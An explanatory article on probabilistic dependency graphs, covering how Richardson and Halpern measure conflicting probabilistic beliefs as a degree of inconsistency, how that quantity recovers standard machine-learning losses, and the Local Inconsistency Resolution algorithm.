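# Probabilistic dependency graphs and Oliver Richardson's program of minimizing inconsistency

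## How a probabilistic dependency graph holds conflicting beliefs and measures the conflict

A probabilistic dependency graph (PDG) represents probabilistic beliefs as a graph whose arrows carry tables of probabilities. Unlike several older models that do something similar, a PDG allows its tables to contradict one another, and a formula measures the contradiction as a single number, the degree of inconsistency. Oliver Richardson, then a doctoral student in computer science at Cornell University, and supervisor Joseph Halpern presented the model in *Probabilistic Dependency Graphs* at the AAAI conference in 2021. They wrote that they wanted to model the process of resolving an inconsistency, so they first had to represent the inconsistency. Richardson has since used the number as a loss function for machine learning and built an algorithm on reducing it. On the web page *Research*, Richardson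 describes the wider aim as foundations for "fallible AI systems".

In the doctoral thesis *A Unified Theory of Probabilistic Modeling, Dependence, and Inconsistency*, Richardson (2024) agrees that inconsistency is bad but objects to ruling it out in advance. Decision theorists have long treated inconsistent probabilities as proof of irrationality, because someone who holds them will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, and the usual advice is to avoid them altogether. Richardson's argument starts from an old saying that a person with one watch always knows the time, while a person with two is never sure. But a person with one watch has no way to confirm the time. Likewise, two experiments that agree are informative only because they could have disagreed, so a representation must be able to hold disagreement for agreement within it to count as confirmation.

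### Joint distributions, tables and Bayesian networks

A joint distribution over some variables gives a probability to every combination of their values, which is enough to answer any probabilistic question about them. Two yes-or-no variables have four combinations and thirty have more than a billion, so nobody can write out the full distribution for a large set of variables.

A conditional probability distribution (cpd) is a table or function that gives the probabilities of one variable's values for each value of another, such as the chance of cancer for smokers and for non-smokers. An unconditional distribution is the special case with no variable to condition on.

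A Bayesian network builds a joint distribution from conditional probability distributions (cpds). The modeller draws arrows between variables, without cycles, and supplies one cpd for each variable given its "parents", the variables with arrows pointing to it. Multiplying the cpds gives the joint distribution. Missing arrows reduce the number of probabilities the modeller must specify, because they represent independence. Once its parents' values are known, a variable is independent of all other variables that can't be reached from it by following the arrows. Since each variable has exactly one cpd and there are no cycles, the cpds can never conflict.

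Richardson and Halpern show what this costs with a character called Grok, who is visiting a neighbouring district. From earlier reading, Grok thinks with probability .95 that guns are illegal there. Conversations with locals suggest, with probability .1, that the law prohibits floomps. So far a Bayesian network with two unconnected variables will do. Then a traumatic experience leaves Grok believing, with probability .92, that "floomp" is another word for gun. If floomps are illegal, guns are illegal too with probability .92; if floomps are legal, guns are legal with probability .92. Together with the .1 for floomps, this implies a probability for guns:

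.1 × .92 + .9 × .08 = .164

That is far from .95, and no joint distribution agrees with all three beliefs. A Bayesian network allows only one table for the guns variable, so Grok has to drop or change something immediately. Richardson and Halpern point out that this may be too soon. Perhaps the conflict comes from two definitions of "gun". In that case, discarding a table would also discard the evidence of the mismatch, and Grok would do better to notice the conflict and look up the law.

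With a PDG, Grok adds an arc from floomps to guns, attaches the .92 table to it, and leaves the .95 unchanged. The old arcs keep their meaning. If the idea about floomps later looks silly, Grok can delete the new arc and restore the earlier state exactly, which a Bayesian update does not allow.

### What a PDG consists of

A PDG is a directed graph whose nodes are variables, each with a set of possible values. Its arcs run from source variables to target variables, and every arc carries a cpd for its target given its source. (Some of the papers say "edge" or "hyperarc" for arc.) Attaching cpds to arcs, instead of to nodes as a Bayesian network does, allows two cpds to describe the same variable. An arc may also have several sources, as when the chance of cancer depends jointly on smoking and second-hand smoke. *Inference for Probabilistic Dependency Graphs* (Richardson, Halpern and De Sa,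 2023) describes a PDG as a collection of cpds and causal assertions, weighted by confidence.

Each arc has two confidence weights. The weight β is the trust in the arc's stated probabilities, and α is the trust in its causal structure, the claim that the source determines the target up to chance. Neither weight is a probability. The thesis suggests a scale for β on which 1 is the trust one would place in a claim from a person worth listening to but far from infallible. The β for a claim is then the number of times one would need to hear it independently from such people to trust it as much as one does. An arc with β = 2 has the same numerical effect as two identical arcs with β = 1. At β = 0 the stated probabilities have no effect, and an infinite β means certainty.

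Combining two PDGs only requires putting the arcs of both in one graph. In another of the 2021 examples, a study finds that 10% of people who use tanning beds get cancer, compared with 1% of a control group, but Grok's mother has always said the figures are 15% and 2%. The combined graph has two arcs from tanning beds to cancer, one for each table of probabilities. By contrast, adding tanning beds to a Bayesian network about smoking and cancer would require enlarging the cancer table to cover every combination of smoking and tanning, and guessing how the two interact.

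### Measuring the disagreement

Grok's mother and the study disagree, but mildly. The beliefs about guns and floomps disagree badly. To tell these cases apart, Richardson and Halpern use relative entropy (KL divergence), a standard quantity from information theory. Suppose an engineer designs a code for outcomes that follow a distribution p, with short codewords for likely outcomes and long ones for rare outcomes. If the outcomes really follow another distribution, μ, the messages will on average be longer than necessary. The relative entropy is that expected excess:

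D(μ ‖ p) = Σₓ μ(x) · ln( μ(x) / p(x) )

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The value is zero exactly when μ and p are equal, and swapping them usually changes it.

Now take any candidate joint distribution μ over all the variables of a PDG. For each arc a, with source S and target T, compare the conditional probabilities in μ with those in the arc's table pₐ, average over the source values as μ distributes them, multiply by the arc's β, and add up. The result is the observational incompatibility of μ with the PDG:

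OInc(μ) = Σₐ βₐ · E[ D( μ(T | s) ‖ pₐ(T | s) ) ], averaging over source values s drawn from μ

A joint distribution that matches every table scores zero. When the tables conflict, no joint distribution matches them all, and the lowest score that any can reach is the degree of inconsistency.

A small case shows the arithmetic. Two sources report on the same event; one puts its probability at .9 and the other at .5, and the modeller trusts them equally, with β = 1 for each. The PDG has one variable and two arcs into it. The score of a candidate probability is then the sum of two relative entropies:

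| Candidate probability | Relative entropy to the .9 source | Relative entropy to the .5 source | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| .50 | .511 | 0 | .511 |
| .70 | .154 | .082 | .236 |
| .75 | .092 | .131 | .223 |
| .90 | 0 | .368 | .368 |

The best compromise is .75. It differs from the plain average, .7, because the formula averages odds and not probabilities: the sources give odds of 9 to 1 and 1 to 1, whose geometric mean is 3 to 1. Richardson (2022), in *Loss as the Inconsistency of a Probabilistic Dependency Graph*, where the sources are two friends, proves a general formula for two distributions p and q with confidences r and s:

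inconsistency = −(r + s) · ln Σₓ ( p(x)^r · q(x)^s )^(1/(r+s))

Here the sum is √(.9 × .5) + √(.1 × .5), or about .894, and −2 times its natural log is exactly ln 1.25, or about .223 nats.

Raising the trust in the first source from 1 to 3 moves the compromise to about .84 and raises the inconsistency to about .305. Richardson proves that adding an arc or increasing a β can never make a PDG less inconsistent, which fits the intuition that believing more things cannot reduce the conflict among them. With unlimited trust in the first source, the compromise is .9 and the inconsistency is .368, the relative entropy in the last row of the table. If one source gives a probability of 1 and the other gives 0, every compromise has an infinite score.

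For Grok, with β = 1 on all three arcs, the same calculation gives a degree of inconsistency of about 1.02 nats, more than four times that of the .9 and .5 sources. In the best compromise, the probability that guns are illegal falls from .95 to .66, and the probability that floomps are illegal rises from .1 to .37. The table linking the two words also changes, with the probability that guns are illegal given that floomps are legal rising from .08 to .46. The conflict between the mother and the study over people who use tanning beds is only about .006 nats.

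Other measures could replace relative entropy here. Richardson acknowledges in his thesis that any measure of discrepancy that is zero only when two distributions are equal would separate consistent PDGs from inconsistent ones, and the 2021 paper allows for other scores. He bases his case for relative entropy partly on its coding interpretation and partly on the quantities the resulting score equals in familiar settings, including the standard training losses of machine learning.

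### Scoring the arrows

Matching the tables does not always single out one distribution. Grok's first two beliefs fix how likely it is that guns are illegal and how likely it is that floomps are, but leave open whether the two go together. A Bayesian network without an arrow settles the matter by declaring them independent. A PDG has a second score for this purpose, the structural deficiency, which looks only at how the arrows fit and ignores the numbers on them. (The 2021 paper's name for it is "information deficiency".)

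The score uses entropy, the average amount of information needed to describe an outcome. Write H(μ) for the entropy of a complete outcome and H(T | S) for what it takes to describe T when S is already known. Then

SDef(μ) = Σₐ αₐ · H(T | S) − H(μ)

The sum is the number of bits needed to describe each arc's target separately, given its source, and the last term is the number needed to describe everything together. For example, two fair coins might each have their own arc, with no arc between them. If the coins are independent, the score is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 bits. If they always land the same way, one bit describes both, and the score is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. The independent coins score lower, as they should when no arc connects them. In a graph with no arcs, the score is −H(μ), so the best distribution is the one with the most entropy, the textbook recommendation for someone who knows nothing else.

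The full score adds the two parts, with a number γ (gamma) to set how much structure counts against observation. The degree of inconsistency, which the papers write with double angle brackets, is the lowest value of that sum:

⟪M⟫ᵧ = the minimum over all μ of OInc(μ) + γ · SDef(μ)

At γ = 0, only the tables matter and α has no effect. The numbers above used this setting. As γ shrinks towards zero without reaching it, the tables still come first, but the structure breaks ties between distributions that fit them equally well. Richardson and Halpern prove that exactly one distribution remains in this limit, provided every β is positive. This distribution is the natural answer to what a PDG implies, and in 2023 Richardson, Halpern and De Sa gave the first practical algorithm for computing it.

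In a PDG, ordinary conditioning on evidence is also a case of resolving a conflict. If a PDG represents a single joint distribution, adding an arc that gives probability 1 to a new observation will usually make it inconsistent. The best-fitting distribution of the enlarged graph is the original one conditioned on that observation.

### Bayesian networks and factor graphs as special cases

Any Bayesian network converts directly into a PDG by placing each variable's table on an arc from its parents. Richardson and Halpern prove that if each α is 1, the best-fitting distribution is the network's own for every γ above zero and every choice of positive β. The network's distribution matches its tables, so its observational incompatibility is zero. It also satisfies the network's independences, so its structural deficiency is zero, the lowest value possible for such a graph. No other distribution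 scores zero on both, so the balance between the two scores doesn't change which distribution fits best.

The result needs the structural term in exactly this form; maximizing entropy instead would not produce it. The thesis gives an example with two fair coins and a third variable with 2ᵏ values. When the coins match, the third variable is uniformly random, and when they differ, it takes one fixed value. The Bayesian network keeps the coins independent, for a total entropy of 2 + k/2 bits. Forcing the coins always to match gives 1 + k bits. With k = 4, the independent coins give 4 bits and the matching coins give 5, so picking the distribution with the most entropy that fits the tables would correlate two coins that should be independent. Structural deficiency avoids this by discounting the randomness that the tables specify.

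Factor graphs, the other standard model, assign non-negative functions called factors to groups of variables, then multiply the factors and rescale the product so that it sums to 1. The cpds of a PDG can be treated as factors and combined in the same way. By another theorem of the 2021 paper, the resulting distribution is the PDG's best-fitting distribution when γ = 1 and all confidence weights are 1, and every factor graph has a matching PDG in the same sense. With unequal weights, the match still holds if β equals γ times α on every arc.

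At other values of γ the two models give different answers. In the simplest example, two sources both put the probability of an event at .7. The factor graph multiplies the probabilities, getting .7 × .7 = .49 for the event and .3 × .3 = .09 against it, which rescales to about .845 for the event (.85 in the paper). The PDG gives .7 as γ goes to zero. Richardson and Halpern count this in favour of PDGs, which is fair if the sources are two reports of the same statistic. But if they are witnesses with separate evidence who started from even odds, Bayes' rule gives .845, so the modeller has to know which situation applies. The thesis attributes the higher figure to the structural weights, because setting α = 1 on both arcs amounts to claiming that two independent mechanisms each determine the event. If the two α weights add up to 1 instead, the answer is .7 for every γ.

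### What the arrows mean

That explanation relies on a reading of the arrows that the 2021 paper never spelled out. In *Qualitative Mechanism Independence*, a NeurIPS 2024 paper, Richardson, Peters and Halpern (2025) concede that the original structural score "lacks justification" and define what it means for a distribution to fit a set of arrows. They treat each arrow as an independent mechanism. A distribution is compatible with the graph if one can add a hidden noise variable for each arrow, all independent of one another, so that each arrow's target is a function of its sources and its noise variable. For graphs without cycles in which each variable has one mechanism, this is equivalent to the independences of a Bayesian network. If two arrows with no sources point to the same variable, that variable must be constant, because two independent coins can always agree only if neither is random.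 More generally, a distribution is compatible with a graph exactly when some causal model with that structure, in a suitably extended sense, could have produced it.

The definition does not require the graph to be acyclic, so it also gives a meaning to cycles, which Bayesian networks do not allow. Two variables with arrows in both directions allow any joint distribution, but a loop of three is more restrictive. Let X and Y be independent fair coins, and let Z record whether they differ. Any two of the three variables are then independent, so each arrow around the loop contributes one bit of conditional entropy, while two bits describe the whole outcome. The structural deficiency is 3 − 2 = 1. Richardson and colleagues prove that a compatible distribution can never score above zero (with each α at 1), so no three mechanisms arranged in a loop could produce these variables. This partly justifies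 the old score as a test for ruling structures out, though a score of zero or less does not establish compatibility, since some incompatible distributions also score in that range.

### Using a graph that is still inconsistent

A PDG yields a best-fitting distribution whether or not its tables agree, and Richardson and Halpern discuss the risk of this in their ethics statement. They hope that PDGs could combine statistical models from many researchers and flag conflicts for people to review, such as when two teams have trained on data with different racial makeups. But they warn that if users decide a PDG "need not wait until it is consistent to be used", it may produce biased and poorly thought-out conclusions. They say PDGs need much more vetting before anyone relies on them to aggregate the world's statistics. Grok's compromise probability of .66 that guns are illegal illustrates the risk.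 None of Grok's sources gave that figure, and if they conflict because "gun" has two definitions, it is wrong for both.

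## The degree of inconsistency as a universal loss function

A loss function is a formula that scores how badly a model is doing, and training a model means adjusting its parameters to lower that score. Squared error penalizes one error of 10 as heavily as a hundred errors of 1, while absolute error penalizes it as heavily as ten errors of 1. Practitioners mostly choose a loss by tradition and by trial and error, and often add extra terms until the results look right. Richardson finds this unsatisfying because a bare formula gives people little to argue about. The 2022 paper, subtitled "Choose Your Model, Not Your Loss Function", proposes that modellers write down what they believe about the situation, and how firmly, as a PDG. The loss is then the PDG's degree of inconsistency, with γ set to zero except where noted.

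### From beliefs to standard losses

The simplest case has one variable, X, and two beliefs about it. One is a distribution p(X). The other is that X certainly equals some value x. Any candidate distribution that gives some probability to another value has an infinite relative entropy to the second belief, which gives that value a probability of zero. This leaves a single candidate, the one that puts all its probability on x. It matches the observation perfectly, so the only cost comes from p:

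inconsistency = 1 · ln( 1 / p(x) ) = −ln p(x)

If a forecaster gives rain a probability of .9, the inconsistency is .105 nats if it rains and 2.303 nats if it stays dry. Information theorists call this quantity surprisal. In machine learning it is the negative log-likelihood, perhaps the most popular objective for training generative models.

To go from one observation to a dataset, we replace x with the frequencies in the data and give them unlimited confidence. Again the only candidate left is the data's own distribution. The inconsistency is now the cross-entropy (the model's average surprisal over the data) minus the entropy of the data. That entropy doesn't depend on the model, so it doesn't affect training. If 9 of 10 observations are "yes" and the model gives "yes" a probability of .5, the cross-entropy is .693, the entropy of the data is .325, and the inconsistency is .368.

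Richardson proves similar results for other common losses:

| Beliefs in the graph | Confidence | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| A predictor of Y from X; a dataset of labelled examples | 1 in the predictor, unlimited in the data | Cross-entropy, minus a constant |
| A predictor and a true labelling, both without noise; a distribution over inputs | β in the inputs, anything in the other two | −β · ln(accuracy) |
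| A predictor and a labelling, each with Gaussian noise of variance 1; a distribution over inputs | 1 in the predictor, unlimited in the other two | Half the mean squared error |
| A model with parameter θ; a prior q over θ; a particular value of θ; a dataset | 1 in the model, β in the prior, unlimited in the data | Cross-entropy + β · ln(1/q(θ)), minus a constant |

In the accuracy case, the predictor and the true labelling are both fixed functions. Wherever they disagree, Y would need to have two values at once, so every candidate distribution with a finite score must give those inputs probability zero. The penalty for excluding them depends on how much the modeller trusts the distribution over inputs, not on how much they trust the predictor. Richardson uses this to explain why accuracy gives no gradient for training a predictor. With cross-entropy, the inputs are fixed, and the whole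 penalty for the conflict falls on the predictor.

In the squared-error result, the factor of a half becomes a quarter if the modeller has a confidence of 1 in both the predictor and the labels, but the best predictor stays the same. If the noise varies from input to input, errors on the noisier inputs get less weight.

The last row of the table concerns regularizers, which are terms added to a loss to keep parameters small. A Gaussian prior centred on zero gives βθ²/2 plus a constant, which is the standard L2 regularizer. A Laplace prior, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, gives β|θ|, the L1 regularizer. The link between regularizers and priors was already well known. The PDG version adds that the regularizer's strength, which people normally tune by experiment, can be read as the confidence in the prior.

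### Two beliefs about one variable

Two distributions p and q over the same variable, with confidences r and s, have a closed formula for their inconsistency, which gave .223 nats for the sources at .9 and .5. The derivation is short. The score of a candidate μ is r·D(μ‖p) + s·D(μ‖q). Let g be the weighted geometric mean of p and q, rescaled to sum to 1, and let Z be the sum before rescaling. Collecting the logarithms gives

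score of μ = (r + s) · D(μ‖g) − (r + s) · ln Z, where Z = Σₓ ( p(x)^r · q(x)^s )^(1/(r+s))

The first term is zero when μ equals g and positive otherwise, so g is the best compromise and the second term is the inconsistency.

With unlimited confidence in p and a confidence of 1 in q, the formula becomes the relative entropy D(p‖q). For the .9 and .5 sources this is .368, the same as for the dataset above, because a dataset is a source in which the modeller has unlimited confidence. Swapping the two confidences gives .511. The asymmetry of relative entropy therefore reflects which of the two beliefs the modeller holds with unlimited confidence.

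Other confidences give the Rényi divergences, a family of measures that Alfréd Rényi introduced in 1961 and that includes relative entropy as a limiting case. The Rényi divergence of order a is

Dₐ(p‖q) = 1/(a − 1) · ln Σₓ p(x)^a · q(x)^(1−a)

and the inconsistency equals s times the divergence of order r/(r + s). Keeping s at 1 and raising r from 1 to 3 and then without limit moves the order from 1/2 to 3/4 and then to 1. For the two sources, the inconsistency rises from .223 to .305 to .368. Richardson states that every Rényi divergence arises this way, but orders above 1 would require a negative confidence, which has no sensible meaning as trust.

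### Monotonicity and the variational autoencoder

Those three numbers could not have fallen, because adding arcs or raising confidence never lowers inconsistency. This result is called the monotonicity lemma. For any fixed candidate distribution, a new arc adds a nonnegative term to the score, and a larger β gives more weight to an existing nonnegative term. Every candidate's score therefore rises or stays the same, and so does the lowest score, which is the inconsistency.

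The lemma's most useful application is to the variational autoencoder (VAE), a generative model that Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced. A VAE represents data X, such as an image, by a smaller code Z. It has a prior p(Z) over codes, a decoder d(X|Z) that turns codes into images, and an encoder e(Z|X) that turns images into codes. A PDG can include both the prior and the encoder, even though both are probability tables for Z, whereas a Bayesian network allows only one table per variable.

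Before the encoder is added, the prior and decoder define a joint distribution, and adding an observed image x gives an inconsistency of −ln p(x), as in the simplest case. The code Z doesn't add to this, because the best candidate gives Z its correct distribution given x. Training should make this inconsistency small, but p(x) is a sum over every possible code, and there are usually far too many to sum over.

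Now add the encoder with unlimited confidence. The only candidate with a finite score sets X to x and draws Z from e(Z|x), so the inconsistency is

D( e(Z|x) ‖ p(Z) ) + Σ_z e(z|x) · ln( 1 / d(x|z) )

The first part measures how far the encoder's codes stray from the prior. The second is the reconstruction error, the average surprisal of the decoder at the original image. Their sum is the standard VAE loss, the negative of the "evidence lower bound" (ELBO). Because the second graph is the first graph plus one arc, the lemma gives

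−ln p(x) ≤ −ELBO(x)

Textbooks use this bound to justify the loss, and normally derive it from Jensen's inequality. The two sides are equal when the encoder gives the correct distribution of codes for x.

For example, if two codes are equally likely and a decoder produces x with probability .8 from the first and .2 from the second, then p(x) is .5 and the surprisal of x is .693 nats. An encoder that ignores the image and gives each code a probability of .5 has a loss of .916. One that gives the first code its correct probability of .8 has a reconstruction error of .500 and a divergence from the prior of .193, for a total loss of .693.

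A popular variant, the β-VAE, multiplies the first part of the loss by a constant, also written β. Richardson shows that this constant is the confidence in the prior p(Z). The lemma also gives a pictorial proof that passing two distributions through the same noisy process can't make them easier to tell apart (the data-processing inequality). The proof adds an arc for the process, splits the original variable into two copies that must be equal, and then deletes that requirement. The first two steps don't change the inconsistency, and the deletion can't raise it.

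### Training on corrupted data and a simulation

All these losses already existed. To show that the method can also help where no standard loss exists, Richardson considers someone who wants to train a predictor of Y from X but has only an imperfect simulation and partly corrupted data.

The obvious approach is to pool samples from the data and the simulation, which trains the predictor on a mixture of the two. The corresponding PDG has a switch that selects the data or the simulation for each example, with complete confidence in the selected source. Richardson objects that this treats the sources as unrelated, so neither can be used to correct the other's errors. Alternatively, one can train on the data but weight each example by its probability under the simulation. The best predictor is then proportional to the product of the two distributions.

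The PDG that Richardson recommends has an arc for the data and an arc for the simulation, both describing X and Y, with weights that reflect how much the modeller trusts each. The predictor is a third arc. Its best setting is the weighted geometric mean of the two sources. For one input and equal weights, the three methods give these probabilities for a label:

| Method | Simulation .9, data .5 | Both .7 |
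|---|---|---|
| Pool the samples | .70 | .70 |
| Weight the data by the simulation | .90 | .845 |
| PDG with equal confidence | .75 | .70 |

Weighting the data by the simulation fails when the sources agree, because it combines two reports of .7 into .845, as a factor graph does. Richardson again attributes this to the structural weights, because a PDG needs a large γ and an α of 1 on both sources to reproduce that loss. By a related theorem, when all weights and γ are 1, a PDG's inconsistency is minus the logarithm of the matching factor graph's normalizing constant, a quantity known in physics as free energy. Two sources that both give .7 then have an inconsistency of .545 nats, even though they agree exactly.

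The advantage over pooling is clearest for labels that have a very low probability in one source. If a wrong label has a frequency of 10% in the data because of corruption and a probability of 0.1% in the simulation, pooling gives it about 5%, while the geometric mean gives it 1% before rescaling. The same behavior is harmful if the simulation is wrong, because a label with zero probability in the simulation stays at zero however often it appears in the data. The argument is purely mathematical, and Richardson did not train a predictor with the recommended loss to test whether it does better in practice.

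### The cost of computing inconsistency

Pooling only requires averaging over samples, but computing the PDG loss requires finding the best joint distribution, which is hard in general. The familiar losses avoid this search because their infinite confidences usually leave only one joint distribution with a finite score. With finite confidences on a large graph, the search can't be avoided this way.

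Richardson and colleagues prove that even deciding whether a PDG is consistent is NP-hard, so a fast general method would also solve a huge class of puzzles that have no known fast solution. This isn't surprising, since arcs with probabilities of 0 and 1 can express logical rules. Calculating the degree of inconsistency is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to such a puzzle. Approximating the degree is no easier in the worst case.

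Their 2023 algorithm makes the problem manageable for some graphs. It first rewrites the search as a convex optimization problem, in which any local minimum is also the overall minimum. Each relative entropy is a sum of terms of the form m · ln(m/p), where m is a probability in the candidate distribution. The algorithm introduces a new number u for each term, requires that u ≥ m · ln(m/p), and minimizes the β-weighted sum of the u's. At the minimum, each u with positive weight equals its term, so the sum equals the inconsistency. Constraints of this form define an exponential cone, which commercial solvers can handle.

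When γ shrinks towards zero, the algorithm needs two rounds. The first finds a distribution that fits the tables as well as possible. Richardson and colleagues prove that all such distributions have the same conditional probabilities along every arc with a positive β. The second round holds those probabilities fixed and minimizes the structural deficiency, which is convex under that restriction but not in general.

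The joint distribution still has far too many entries to write down, so the algorithm groups the variables into overlapping clusters arranged as a tree, with every arc inside some cluster. Another theorem shows that when two PDGs are joined, the variables of one are independent of those of the other given the variables they share. This holds in every best-fitting distribution with γ above zero or approaching it. The algorithm therefore only needs to store a small distribution for each cluster and require neighbouring clusters to agree on the variables they share.

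The running time grows roughly as

(N + A)⁴ · V^(4(T+1))

for N variables with at most V values each, A arcs, and a treewidth of T, which is one less than the size of the largest cluster. For yes-or-no variables, the second factor is 256 when the graph is a simple tree (T = 1) and about 18 trillion when T is 10. So the time is polynomial in the size of the graph as long as the graph stays close to a tree.

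Computing inconsistency is also enough to answer ordinary probability questions. One can find the probability of an event by adding an arc that gives it a trial probability, then adjusting that probability until the total inconsistency is lowest. Richardson and colleagues prove that this value is the event's probability in the best-fitting distribution, and that a search which repeatedly narrows the range of trial values finds it in few steps.

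They tested the algorithm against Adam and L-BFGS, two general-purpose optimizers. In the first experiment, they generated 300 random PDGs with 5 to 9 variables and 7 to 14 arcs, and ran each optimizer at four learning rates, keeping the best result. The algorithm was much more accurate than the optimizers, and much faster on small graphs. As the graphs grew, its two-round version remained faster than L-BFGS and about as fast as Adam, but the version for a fixed positive γ became much slower. All versions needed more memory than the optimizers, which could handle larger models.

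A second experiment used the clusters, with 8 to 32 variables and treewidths from 1 to 4. The convex solver's advantage was larger, but partly because of how the comparison was set up. The optimizers had only a penalty to push neighbouring clusters to agree. It turned out too small, and correcting the disagreements afterwards undid much of the optimizers' progress. On real Bayesian networks from a public repository, the solver handled all of the small ones and some of the medium ones. Its answers matched those of belief propagation, a standard algorithm that passes messages between neighbouring parts of a graph, but it was much slower. These graphs are tiny compared with a modern neural network, so the algorithm does not make inconsistency a practical training loss at that scale.

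### How universal is it?

Richardson puts "universal" in quotation marks, and there are good reasons for caution. Most of the results recover losses that people already used. One exception is the loss for corrupted data, and the later work on Local Inconsistency Resolution adds a new loss for GFlowNets, networks that learn to generate objects in proportion to a reward. The inconsistency score is a sum of relative entropies, so it naturally yields losses made of logarithms. Richardson concedes that the simplest case is "in some ways" entirely unsurprising.

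A more serious objection is that the modeller chooses both the graph and the confidences, and with enough freedom can get almost any loss. In one construction from the paper, the modeller starts with any nonnegative cost c(x), adds a true-or-false variable that is certainly true, and adds an arc from X that makes this variable true with probability e^(−c(x)). If the modeller has unlimited confidence in the distribution of X, the inconsistency is exactly the average cost. Because this works for every such cost, the framework alone can't determine which one to use.

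Richardson answers that the construction only works with implausible beliefs. Suppose two outcomes are equally likely and have losses of 0 and 2, for an average of 1. If the confidence in those probabilities is 1 instead of infinite, the inconsistency falls to .566, and the best-fitting distribution cuts the probability of the outcome with the higher loss from .5 to .12. Richardson says the PDG "squirms", meaning that the conflict is reduced by changing the probabilities of the outcomes. In supervised learning with an arbitrary loss on pairs of labels, even infinite β weights don't prevent this. The modeller also has to set α to 1 on the data and the predictor and let γ grow without limit, which leaves a brittle model that is hard to combine with others.

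The main defence of this approach is that people can check and criticize a model in ways they can't with a bare loss. Minimizing squared error assumes Gaussian noise with constant variance, which people can check by looking at the errors. Using cross-entropy means treating the dataset as certain, a poor assumption if a tenth of the labels are wrong. Writing the loss as a PDG makes these assumptions explicit and determines how the loss changes when one of them is changed.

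The defence is stronger for the tables than for the confidences. A prior over parameters can enter a graph with 1,000 observations in two reasonable ways. If each observation has its own variable, setting β to 1 for the prior gives the usual Bayesian balance between prior and data. If a single arc carries the frequencies of the whole dataset, as in Richardson's regularizer result, the loss is an average over observations, and the same balance requires a β of 1/1,000. Both graphs describe the same data and the same prior, so the number that expresses a given confidence in the prior depends on how the modeller draws the graph. In practice, many people would still choose that number by testing which value predicts best on new data, as they do with regularizers now.

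## Local Inconsistency Resolution: choosing what to look at and what to change

The inconsistency of a large PDG is so hard to compute that training on the whole graph at once is often impossible. *The Local Inconsistency Resolution Algorithm* (Richardson, 2023) proposes an algorithm, Local Inconsistency Resolution (LIR), that repeatedly picks one part of the graph to look at and one part to change, then reduces the inconsistency there. This workshop paper contained no experiments. *Local Inconsistency Resolution* (Samiei, Shakerinava and colleagues, 2026), an AISTATS conference paper, adds an implementation, tests and two new applications. Its seven authors include Richardson, who is the corresponding author, and the deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio.

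### One step of the algorithm

LIR needs a PDG whose tables have adjustable parameters, which can be anything from a single probability to the weights of a neural network. Each step begins with the choice of a focus, which consists of an attention mask and a control mask. The attention mask sets how much each arc counts, and an arc with weight zero is ignored. The control mask sets how far each arc's parameters may move. Zero holds them fixed, and infinity lets them move until no further change helps. The 2026 paper treats α, β and γ as parts of the attention mask, so an arc's weight can differ from one step to the next.

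The program then computes the inconsistency of the graph under those weights and moves the controlled parameters in the direction that lowers it fastest. For small steps, the update is

new θ = θ − χ · ∇⟪φ ⊙ M(θ)⟫

where θ stands for the parameters, φ for the attention mask, χ for the control mask and ∇ for the gradient with respect to θ. After the update, the program chooses a new focus, usually from a fixed list, and starts again.

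In the earlier example, two sources give an event probabilities of .9 and .5, with an inconsistency of .223 nats and a best compromise of .75. If we attend to both with a weight of 1 and let only the first change, we can find the gradient by holding the compromise fixed and calculating how quickly its relative entropy to the first source changes as that source moves. The slope is −.75/.9 + .25/.1, or about 1.67. With a control value of .03, the first source drops by .05 to .85, and the inconsistency falls to .154. With unlimited control, it would drop to .5, eliminating the conflict.

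A narrow view underestimates the total conflict, because removing an arc can never raise the inconsistency. Suppose a third source also puts the event at .9. All three together have an inconsistency of .280, but someone who looks only at the first two sees .223. If that person moves the first source to .5, the conflict in view disappears, but the first source no longer agrees with the third, and the total rises to .314. Richardson acknowledges this danger in the 2023 paper and defends the restrictions as realistic, since people can't see or change everything they believe at once.

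### Accepting a correction in part

A control value between zero and infinity means accepting a correction only in part. *Learning with Confidence* (Richardson 2025) develops a general theory of such updates. Confidence here means how much a learner trusts incoming information, not how probable that information is. A person who already believes something with probability .95 can ignore an unreliable source's report of it and still think it very probably true. Accurate data can also deserve little trust. For example, someone who wants a program to screen job applications with less discrimination should give low confidence to accurate records of past hiring decisions.

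Suppose a learner gives an event a probability of .2, and then hears that it happened. Full trust raises the probability to 1, and going half way raises it to .6. Going half of the remaining way gives .8, which is three quarters of the distance from .2 to 1. In general, going a fraction s of the way and then a fraction s′ of the rest adds up to

s + s′ − s·s′

so half way twice gives .75. Taking −ln(1 − s) turns this rule into ordinary addition: half way counts as .693 and three quarters as 1.386. The number of training steps on an example is also an additive measure of confidence. Partial updates are reversible, whereas full trust destroys the earlier belief.

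A learner can fully trust an uncertain report. Jeffrey's rule, a standard way to learn a statement such as "the probability of rain is .7", sets the learner's probability of rain to exactly .7 whatever it was before, so Richardson counts it as full trust.

Bayesian updating is a special case of the theory. It multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales. A more general version first raises the probability of the evidence to a power c, the learner's confidence. If two hypotheses are equally probable and the evidence is four times as likely under one as under the other, Bayes' rule (c = 1) gives odds of 4 to 1, while c = ½ gives 2 to 1. Richardson proves that these learners are the ones whose loss is an expected value, and so is linear in the probabilities. Relative entropy is not linear, so the losses behind PDGs belong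 to a wider class. The theory does not specify how much confidence an observation deserves, which Richardson calls a key open question.

### Training, inference and adversarial examples

The simplest application of LIR involves an image x, a label y and a network that assigns probabilities to labels. When the image and label are observed with certainty, the inconsistency is −ln p(y|x). If the label is "cat" and the network gives "cat" a probability of .2, the inconsistency is 1.61 nats. A step of LIR can reduce it by changing the image, the label or the network.

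Changing the network's parameters to make "cat" more probable is ordinary training. The control value then corresponds roughly to the learning rate times the number of training steps. Changing the label is inference. The label moves until it matches the network's output, which assigns a probability of .2 to "cat" and .8 to everything else. Changing the image while holding the network and label fixed produces an adversarial example, an input altered slightly so that a network gives it a chosen label.

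Adversarial training, a standard defence against adversarial examples, alternates between two foci. In the first, the algorithm adjusts a copy of the image to make the network give a wrong label, while a Gaussian belief centred on the original image penalizes large changes. In the second, it adjusts the network to give the altered image the right label.

Samiei and colleagues conclude that researchers' attention to adversarial examples is "no accident", because inputs and parameters play the same mathematical role. This explains why the same gradient method works on both, but not why changes too small for people to notice are often enough to fool a network, which is what made adversarial examples surprising.

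### Expectation-maximization and other algorithms

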